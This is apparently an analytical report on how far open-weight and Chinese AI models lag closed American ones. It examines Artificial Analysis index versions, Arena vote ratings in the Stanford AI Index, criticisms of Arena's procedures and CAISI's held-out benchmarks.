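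One open-weight family, Kimi, improved quickly at agentic office work. Kimi K2.6 reached an Elo rating of 1,520 on GDPval-AA, up from 1,309 for Kimi K2.5. By the usual Elo formula, a 211-point lead means winning about 77 percent of comparisons. Open models were still weak at agentic coding, judging by Terminal-Bench Hard. These results don't show how fast the open frontier as a whole advanced on either kind of work, because the first compares one model with its predecessor and the second compares open models with their rivals on a single date.

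### The same models under two versions

Artificial Analysis switched the index to version 4.1 in June, a change it described as a shift toward agentic work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version replaced three agentic tests with harder or revised versions, gave agentic tests more weight and dropped IFBench, on which the best models had become hard to tell apart. The table compares five models' scores under the two versions.

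| Model | v4.0, 30 April | v4.1, 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (closed) | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (open-weight) | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April and 12 points behind in June, although neither model had changed. A reader comparing the two published gaps would conclude that open-weight models had lost a lot of ground in seven weeks.

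The new tests favoured only some closed models, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost as many points as Kimi K2.6, so the gap between them stayed at 3 points, and Gemini's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro shrank from 5 points to 2. GPT-5.5 lost far fewer points than the other four models, as did Claude Opus 4.8, which fell from 61.4 on 7 June to 56. Most of the wider gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 therefore reflects how well the strongest closed models do on the revised tests.

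The change also reordered the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two points below Kimi K2.6 under version 4.0 and a point above it under version 4.1. A strict lag depends on the order of scores, so a new index version can change the lag as well as the point gap.

Later versions of the index changed the scores again. In August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an updated version of DeepSeek's model, had 53, according to a comparison on the programmer Willison's weblog (Willison, 2026). Artificial Analysis reported in September that the two models scored 51 and 36 under version 4.3, so the gap had grown from 10 points to 15.

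Even a change of grader can shift scores. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of the tests and updated the customer-service test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nearly half the gap between open and closed models in late April.

Version 5.0 followed on 27 October, and version 5.0.1 in November. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of its table of open-weight models, ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first on 17 November with 46 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was next with 33, followed by GLM-5.3 with 32 and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, with 31.

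Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new open-weight leader, scores 46 under version 5.0.1, about the same as MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored in September under an earlier version. Open-weight models have still improved, because MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 30 under version 5.0.1, 16 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 under version 4.3, so subtracting Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46 from that score doesn't give a valid gap.

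Closed models also advanced. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, and Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* placed it and Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In November, according to headlines from Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon then scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' table of open-weight models omits these closed models, so it shows which open model leads but not how far it trails the frontier.

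### A lag calculated from the index

Artificial Analysis reports its gaps in points. In June 2026, yaroslavvb converted them to months, using version 4.1 scores for all models, whatever their release date, so that changes to the index could not affect the result. The data, copied from the company's website on 17 June, covered 324 open-weight models. The calculation used only the 23 that had scored higher than every earlier open-weight model.

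For each of the 23 open models, yaroslavvb calculated the lag as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached at least the same score. A closed model that scored even slightly lower does not count, and the matched closed model may score higher than the open one.

| Open-weight model | First closed model with at least its score | Lag at release |
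|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months, the longest since the end of 2024 or before |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months, the shortest |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

Every open-weight model trails the closed frontier by at least 2.2 months, whereas Llama 3.1 405B had caught up under Epoch's more lenient rule of October 2025.

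These are lags on release days, so they aren't directly comparable to Epoch's daily averages. If no other open-weight model had passed DeepSeek V4 Pro before GLM-5.2 came out almost two months later, the lag would have grown to about four months by then.

The time lag and the point gap can also move in opposite directions. When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, it was 11 points behind GPT-5.5 on the version 4.1 scale. GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind Claude Fable 5, but its lag was more than a month longer than DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

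Applying version 4.1 to all dates makes the early rankings less reliable, as yaroslavvb acknowledges. Its tests suit the models of 2026, and models from 2023 score so low on them that their order is partly noise. Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, scored above Mixtral 8×7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B, which were all stronger at the time. It would have counted as a record-setter, so yaroslavvb removed it by hand. The same noise can affect which closed model counts as the first to reach a given score. The lags for 2026 are more reliable because the scores are well above the bottom of the scale.

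Lag estimates still depend on the tests used. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier by matching it with GPT-5, while the Artificial Analysis index places it level with the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. These different matches account for most of the difference between the two lag estimates.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis now uses a second score, the Progress Index, to chart change over time. Its *AI Trends* page describes the score as an estimate of general capability, made by applying item response theory to results from the company's own tests. An earlier Japanese edition of the page, *AIトレンド*, charted the frontier over time with scores from Intelligence Index version 4.3.

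Like the ECI, the Progress Index can place models that were given different tests on the same scale, so Artificial Analysis can retire a test and still compare old and new models. The ECI combines results from many sources, whereas the Progress Index uses only those that Artificial Analysis measured. The index's results still depend on which tests the company runs.

*AI Trends* charts the Progress Index separately for each country and for open-weight and closed models. It shows the gaps between these groups as curves but doesn't give them in points or months. However, the company lists the scores of open-weight models, which allows a partial check against the Intelligence Index.

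| Open-weight model | Intelligence Index v5.0.1, 17 November | Progress Index v1, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 341 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 33 | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 323 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | 30 | 322 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 321 |

The Progress Index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The two indices rank these five models in the same order, apart from the tie at 30 points. Tencent's Hy4 is second in the Progress Index table with 327 but does not appear in the Intelligence Index table from three days earlier.

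Kimi K3.1 Pro is the top open-weight model on both the Intelligence Index and the Progress Index. Its strict lag could differ between the two only if they differ on which earlier closed models scored higher, and their agreement on the top open-weight model doesn't show whether they do. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads DeepSeek's model by 39 percent on the Intelligence Index and 5 percent on the Progress Index, but these percentages aren't directly comparable because the scales have different zero points.

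### Training for the tests

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, questions how much can be learned from any such number about the models people use. He calls the Intelligence Index the most popular benchmark for commenting on the gap. He argues that benchmarks shift to new subjects every 12 to 18 months, and that their scores match everyday usefulness more closely at some times than at others. His example is Google's Gemini 3, which did extremely well on benchmarks but, in his view, hardly mattered in the practical use of AI agents.

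Lambert also explains how open-weight developers can keep up on an index without keeping up everywhere. Developers now train models largely in reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks with automatic scoring. According to Lambert, the leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to match the scores as long as someone can build an environment that copies or resembles a test in the index. He expects them to struggle more with specialised work in law, accounting or healthcare, where training data are harder to get.

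Lambert thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, but he rejects the idea that overfitting alone explains their results. Open-weight models are far behind on some unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others. He finds them less robust in use, for example when working with long contexts.

Changes to the index since April fit part of this account. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40 percent in version 4.2 to make the index harder to game. The share rose to 45 percent in version 4.3 and to more than half in version 5.0. Between August and September, as the weight of private tests rose, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 widened by five points.

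But the company added harder tests and more professional work at the same time, and either change could have widened the gap even if no developer had trained its models for the tests beforehand. The April results don't isolate the effect of privacy either, because the three open-weight models trailed GPT-5.5 by at least 15 points both on CritPt, whose answers are private, and on Terminal-Bench Hard, whose tasks are public.

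Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself, using the same instructions and grading rules for every model. Unlike in collections of published results, a developer can't raise its average by reporting only its best results or choosing a favourable setup. The models being compared also take the same tests, so their order doesn't depend on statistical links through other models, as it can on the ECI.

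Test conditions differ in some respects. In some tests, models that accept images receive page images as well as text, while others receive only text. The judges in AA-Briefcase's pairwise comparisons are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all closed American models. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce the effect of any bias a judge might have toward its own model family, but this would not remove a bias toward the style of closed models if all three shared it.

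Complete results also take time to rebuild after each version change. Raschka (2026), who adds the index to an online gallery of model architectures, found pages on the company's website for 87 of his models. On 2 November, six days after version 5.0 came out, only 15 of them had a total under that version. He notes that some totals are estimates until the company finishes its own tests. Calculating the lag under version 5.0 requires scores for the older closed models that an open-weight model might have matched, so after each new version, the point gap can be calculated before the lag.

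## Human preference ratings and the Stanford AI Index

The Stanford AI Index, an annual report, bases its headline figures on China and on open-weight models on ratings from Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 rating points, or 2.7 percent. With that lead, the American model should win about 55.6 percent of the votes between the two. The lead also corresponds to the Chinese model being about four months behind.

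### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and receives two answers, labelled Model A and Model B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote the answers. The platform chooses which models to pair and changes how often each one appears as it adds and retires models.

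A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. On the scale used for chess ratings, the prediction is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50 percent chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives the leader 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a curve of the same shape, but compares a model with a benchmark instead of another model.

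Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* how Arena estimates the strengths. Each vote becomes one row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model wins and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Shared opponents link models that have never been compared directly, much as shared benchmarks do in the ECI. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper describing the platform, promised a public dataset of 100,000 votes. By November 2026 Arena had collected 9.2 million.

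### Style control

People tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers, even when the content is no better. Arena's style control tries to separate the effects of style and content by adding to the regression the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates how much each difference sways voters, and the models' strengths then reflect the preferences that these differences don't explain.

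Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length mattered far more than any formatting feature. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

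When Arena introduced style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small closed models, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, as did Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model of the time, which came third on hard prompts. The same correction could have lowered the rank of another open-weight model that wrote longer answers.

Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If the regression attributes all of that advantage to length, the model gets no credit for the better answer. They can't tell how often this happens because their evidence comes from observed votes, not from an experiment that varied length alone.

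### The figures in the 2026 and 2025 editions

For the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI exported Arena's rating history in March 2026, with style control on. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points. The best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, had 1,454.

The gap between closed and open-weight models was thus 49 points. Stanford HAI gives it as 3.4 percent in the body of the chapter and 3.3 percent in the highlights, probably because 49 points is 3.4 percent of GLM-5's rating and 3.3 percent of Claude's. In August 2024 the gap had been only 7 points, or 0.5 percent, because of Llama 3.1 405B. In May 2023 it had been 174 points, or 15.2 percent, between GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, an early open model.

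Stanford HAI describes the 49-point open-weight gap as having "reopened" and the 39-point Chinese gap as having "effectively closed". The gaps are nearly the same size, and the descriptions differ mostly because the starting points do. The open-weight comparison starts from August 2024, when open-weight models had almost caught up, while the comparison between countries starts from 2023, when the American lead was large. By Stanford HAI's figures, the Chinese gap has also widened since its low point in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400 points, 5 behind OpenAI's o1.

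In the highlights, Stanford HAI also writes that American and Chinese models have repeatedly traded places at the top, but in the one pair of ratings it gives for early 2025, the Chinese model is behind. It writes that six of Arena's top ten models are closed, but its chart of the top 15 contains only closed models. The highlight about China in *Technical Performance* (2026), Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter, doesn't mention Arena, so someone who reads only that paragraph could mistake 2.7 percent for a difference in general ability.

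The four American companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, were within 25 points of each other. Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic, and DeepSeek was 79 behind. Some retellings have misreported these gaps, including one by the United Nations University that put all six companies within 25 points of each other.

The previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), also used Arena ratings. It reported that the American lead over China shrank from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025, and that the lead of closed models over open-weight models shrank from 8.04 to 1.70 percent. The two gaps were identical in February 2025 because a Google model led with 1,385 points and one DeepSeek model, with 1,362, was both the best Chinese and the best open-weight model.

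The lead in February 2025 was therefore 23 points in the 2025 edition but 5 points in the 2026 edition, which also ranks OpenAI first instead of Google. Style control may account for part of the difference. The 2.7 percent for March 2026 should be compared with the recalculated 0.4 percent for February 2025, not with the 1.7 percent published at the time.

The 2025 edition also compared the two countries' best models on four benchmarks. Each gap is the difference in the percentage of tasks the models got right.

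| Benchmark | Subject | American lead, end of 2023 | American lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 percentage points | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Some press reports combined these figures with the Arena percentages as though they formed one series. A fall from 17.5 percentage points on MMLU to 2.7 percent on Arena is meaningless, because the first number is a share of questions and the second is a ratio of ratings. The gaps at the end of 2024 may also be small because the tests are old and the best models from both countries answer nearly every question correctly.

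### Why the percentage is misleading

Stanford HAI calculates its percentage by dividing the lead in points by the trailing model's rating. Like any percentage gap, it depends on where the scale's zero is set. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, Claude Opus 4.6 would have 503 points and Dola-Seed 464. The lead would still be 39 points and the predicted votes would be the same, but the gap would be 8.4 percent.

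| Comparison | Ratings | Lead in points | Published basis | After subtracting 1,000 | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, February 2025 (2025 edition) | 1,385 and 1,362 | 23 | 1.7% | 6.4% | 53.3% |
| US and China, February 2025 (2026 edition) | 1,405 and 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 50.7% |
| US and China, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 8.4% | 55.6% |
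| Closed and open-weight, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,454 | 49 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 57.0% |

The last column doesn't depend on the scale's zero point and is easier to interpret. For Claude Opus 4.6's 39-point lead over Dola-Seed, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.799), or an expected 55.6 percent of votes. If ties count as half a win for each side, this is the leader's average result, not its share of outright wins. The advantage is modest but real, whereas the 174-point lead of May 2023 corresponds to 73 percent of votes.

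A win rate measures how often voters prefer a model's answers, not how much better those answers are. A vote counts the same whether the voter found one answer slightly clearer or noticed that the other was dangerously wrong.

### The lag in March 2026

Stanford HAI doesn't convert the gap into months, which requires finding when an American model first reached Dola-Seed's score of 1,464. In a copy of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) dated 5 December 2025, Google leads with 1,491 points, ahead of xAI with 1,481 and Anthropic with 1,471. American models had therefore passed Dola-Seed's score by that day, 86 days before the start of March.

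The December table lists developers but not model names. The leading models were probably new, because the six with more than 1,455 points each had fewer than 15,000 votes, while the Google model in seventh place, with 1,451 points, had almost 75,000. The leader was probably Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November.

Like ECI scores, Arena ratings from different dates aren't strictly comparable, but Gemini 3 Pro also ranks above Dola-Seed in Stanford HAI's chart of Arena's top 15 models in early 2026. Measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release, the Chinese lag was 103 days (3.4 months) on 1 March and 133 days (4.4 months) on 31 March. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, which also ranks above Dola-Seed, came out in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro, so measuring from its release would hardly change the result.

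This strict lag is about as long as the four-month average Epoch found for open-weight models under its lenient rule, so a 2.7 percent gap and a four-month lag can describe the same situation.

GLM-5's lag is less certain. Its 1,454 points in March were only 3 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's previous flagship, had in December, and the Google model's rating had a margin of error of 4 points. If GLM-5 was really better, closed models had been ahead of it only since November, so its lag was also about four months. If it was slightly worse, the lag would be measured from the release of an older model and could be much longer. Later votes support the shorter lag, since GLM-5 ranked 22 places above Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2026. Arena publishes its full rating history with and without style control, so anyone can repeat the calculation with exact dates.

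### What votes can and cannot separate

Arena describes its text ranking as a measure of which model is best at everyday chat. Many everyday prompts are easy enough for all the leading models to answer well. If a visitor asks for a polite email or a capital city, the vote will depend on taste or chance, and such votes narrow the rating gaps between models.

Easy prompts could halve the measured gap without anyone manipulating the ratings. If half of the prompts were so easy that votes between Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed split evenly, Claude would have to win about 61 percent of the votes on the other half to reach 55.6 percent overall. Its lead on those harder prompts would be about 79 points, twice the published one.

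Voters can also misjudge answers to the hard prompts, because they often can't check whether a proof is valid or a medical claim is true. A confident answer may beat a correct one. Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that contained invented details about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial interest, which means its judgement isn't a neutral standard, and 500 votes are a small sample. But if many votes barely depend on accuracy, Arena will understate the lead of a model whose main advantage is accuracy.

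A developer can train a model to write in the style voters like without making it better at reasoning. This narrows the gap if the developer is trailing and widens it if the developer is leading. Style control removes the part of this effect that comes from length and formatting, but leaves other features, such as charm or flattery, largely untouched.

Chance also makes the order of the top models uncertain. Distinguishing a 39-point lead from an even match with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 300 direct votes between the two models. A 5-point lead, like o1's over DeepSeek-R1, takes about 18,500. Arena needs fewer direct votes because it also uses both models' results against others, but many of its top models remain too close to rank.

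In Arena's ratings without style control, from a table dated around September 2026, the top four models were all from Anthropic and had between 1,503 and 1,508 points, with margins of error of 3 to 8 points. The leader's true rank could have been anywhere from first to seventh. The best Chinese model, a closed one from Alibaba, had 1,481 points, 27 behind the leader, and could have ranked anywhere from seventh to twenty-fifth. The best open-weight model, from Z.ai, had 1,475 points, 33 behind the leader, and Kimi K3 was three points further back. Both gaps are smaller than those of March, but the date and the treatment of style both differ, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the change.

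### Private testing and unequal sampling

Some critics argue that Arena's procedures favoured the large closed developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which began to investigate after it noticed that one of the open-weight models it had submitted to Arena appeared unusually rarely. They later presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

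Their first criticism is that Arena let developers test unreleased versions of a model anonymously and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested extensively.

Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions have a true rating of 1,400, and chance scatters their measured ratings with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 27 will typically be around 1,410. If the versions really differ, part of the gain is a true difference in popularity, because the developer also learns which version voters prefer.

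LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It estimated that the boost from such testing was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the boost fades as new votes arrive after release. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

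Private testing by Google and OpenAI would widen both published gaps, because their models are American and closed. If the full 11 points had applied to the American leader in March 2026 and none to Dola-Seed, the gap without them would have been 28 points, equivalent to the American model winning 54 percent of votes. That is close to the largest reduction LMArena's estimate allows. Meta's tests would also have widened the American lead over China, but they would have narrowed the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, because Llama 4 was open-weight.

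The second criticism is that Arena showed closed models more often. Singh and colleagues estimated the shares of all Arena data as follows.

| Group | Share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All closed models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open models | 8.9% |

On some days, OpenAI's or Google's models appeared in up to 34 percent of contests. That was about ten times the highest share for the Allen Institute for AI, which develops fully open models, releasing more than the weights, such as the training data and code.

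LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9 percent, not the 8.8 percent it understood the paper to claim. But the paper's open-weight and fully open shares add up to 38.6 percent, so most of the dispute is about which models to call open. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Extra appearances give a model more votes and so a smaller margin of error, but they don't raise its rating by themselves. A developer that sees more Arena prompts may gain an advantage, however, because it can train its models for them. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70 percent increased a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts.

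LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and that a language model grades the answers, so the result doesn't show how much a rating based on human votes would rise. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it does less to rule out the effect itself, because the prompts come from Arena's visitors. Training on Arena data would widen the published gaps relative to the gaps in general ability, because closed American developers received most of the data.

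Finally, Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Of the models removed without notice, 64 percent were open-weight or fully open. A model that no longer appears keeps a rating based on old opponents and prompts. Singh and colleagues show that this can make ratings unreliable, but the error could make the gap look either larger or smaller than it is. The problem should matter less for the newest models, which set the frontier and which Arena still shows. LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly.

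The data end in April 2025, almost a year before Stanford HAI's figures, so they can't show how much private testing or unequal sampling affected the 39 points. These practices may have widened the measured gap by making the leaders look better than they were, while easy prompts and careless votes probably narrowed it.

### Standings in November 2026

The latest ratings show a similar gap in points but a much longer lag. On 22 November 2026, the top 15 entries were all closed American models from Google, Anthropic or Meta (Arena, 2026).

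| Model | Developer | Country and type | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | American, closed | 1,527 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | American, closed | 1,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | American, closed | 1,507 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Chinese, open-weight | 1,481 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Chinese, open-weight | 1,458 |

Another Chinese or open-weight model may have scored higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but none could have scored above 1,493, the rating of the model in fifteenth place. The Chinese and open-weight gaps were therefore each between 34 and 46 points. The leader should win between 54.9 and 56.6 percent of votes against the best Chinese model, almost the same share as in March.

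Claude Opus 4.6, a closed American model released on 5 February 2026, still had 1,503 points, at least 10 more than any Chinese or open-weight model. It was 290 days old, so those models lagged by at least nine and a half months. The lag was more than a year if the best of them also ranked below Gemini 3 Pro, which had fallen to twenty-fourth place.

The lag grew because the American frontier rose more slowly in voters' ratings. In the December 2025 table, the new leader was 40 points ahead of the best older model, so a model could trail it by 39 points and still match the leaders of a few months earlier. In the November 2026 table, only 24 points separate Gemini 4 Carbon from Claude Opus 4.6, which was released more than nine months earlier. At that pace, a gap of about 40 points amounts to a much longer lag.

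## Lags on unpublished and specialised tests

If open-weight developers train for public benchmarks more than closed developers do, their models should lag further behind on held-out tests, whose questions developers can't see. In a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the held-out ones. But held-out tests also tend to cover more unusual skills, and evaluators often have to run open-weight models on different servers for these tests. Either difference could lengthen the lag by itself.

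### DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI based its estimate of an eight-month lag on nine benchmarks from five domains, including two held-out tests. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is scored on the share of hidden checks the new version passes. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of abstract puzzles. A few third parties may have seen the semi-private puzzles.

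| Benchmark | Domain | Held-out | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Points behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | No | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
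| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | No | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is far behind on both held-out tests, but the widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public collection of hacking puzzles. CAISI assembled the collection, and DeepSeek's technical report doesn't include it. A public test that few developers pay attention to may work much like a held-out one, because they have little reason to prepare for it. The small gaps at the bottom of the table are less informative because all three models score above 90 percent on the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a difference.

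The two software engineering tests make the best comparison because they belong to the same domain. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 1.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified and 4.5 times on PortBench. However, the tasks differ, since SWE-Bench Verified consists of problems that users reported in well-known programs, whereas PortBench requires rewriting a whole program.

To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler relative of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works with individual questions instead of benchmark averages and predicts the chance that model i solves question j as follows:

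pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. Unlike Epoch's formula, this one has no slope, so it treats every question as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones.

CAISI gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Otherwise, the 489 problems of SWE-Bench Verified would have far outweighed the 30 of OTIS-AIME. But this weighting can make a single test very influential. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in the table, so it appears to count for a fifth of the total, as much as all the mathematics tests together. A reader who cares little about abstract puzzles could reasonably prefer a shorter estimate than eight months.

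On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800. GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds and should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI is an American government body that judges Chinese models partly on a test outsiders can't inspect. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap between the two countries while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. CAISI describes the American lead as roughly eight months overall. The two charts don't necessarily conflict, because a constant lag in months produces a widening gap in points whenever progress speeds up.

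The suspicion of bias is harder to dismiss. PortBench is kept secret so that developers can't tune their models to it, but this also means nobody outside can check whether it is fair. CAISI committed to its full set of tests in advance, so it couldn't drop those on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did well, but it could still have favoured kinds of tests on which American models were already known to excel. The best evidence against bias is ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI didn't write and on which DeepSeek V4 Pro still scored 33 points below GPT-5.5. DeepSeek also had an interest in the outcome when it chose which results to publish.

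### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI had changed the tests. It had removed ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test. PortBench was the only held-out test of capability left, and GLM-5.2 did no better on it than DeepSeek V4 Pro had. The two scored 42 and 44 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

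Z.ai says GLM-5.2's programming ability lies between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. It was also well behind the older Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent in the spring.

GLM-5.2's weak result on PortBench fits the idea that open-weight developers such as Z.ai tune their models to public tests, but it could also reflect the particular work that PortBench requires. Two programming tests can rank even strong closed models in opposite order. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 points on PortBench.

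### Public and held-out benchmarks side by side

Using more tests makes the result depend less on any one of them. The team that runs WeirdML analysed 17 benchmarks, taking most of the data from Epoch AI's collection.

| | Public | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
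| Lag in May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | 8 to 10 months |

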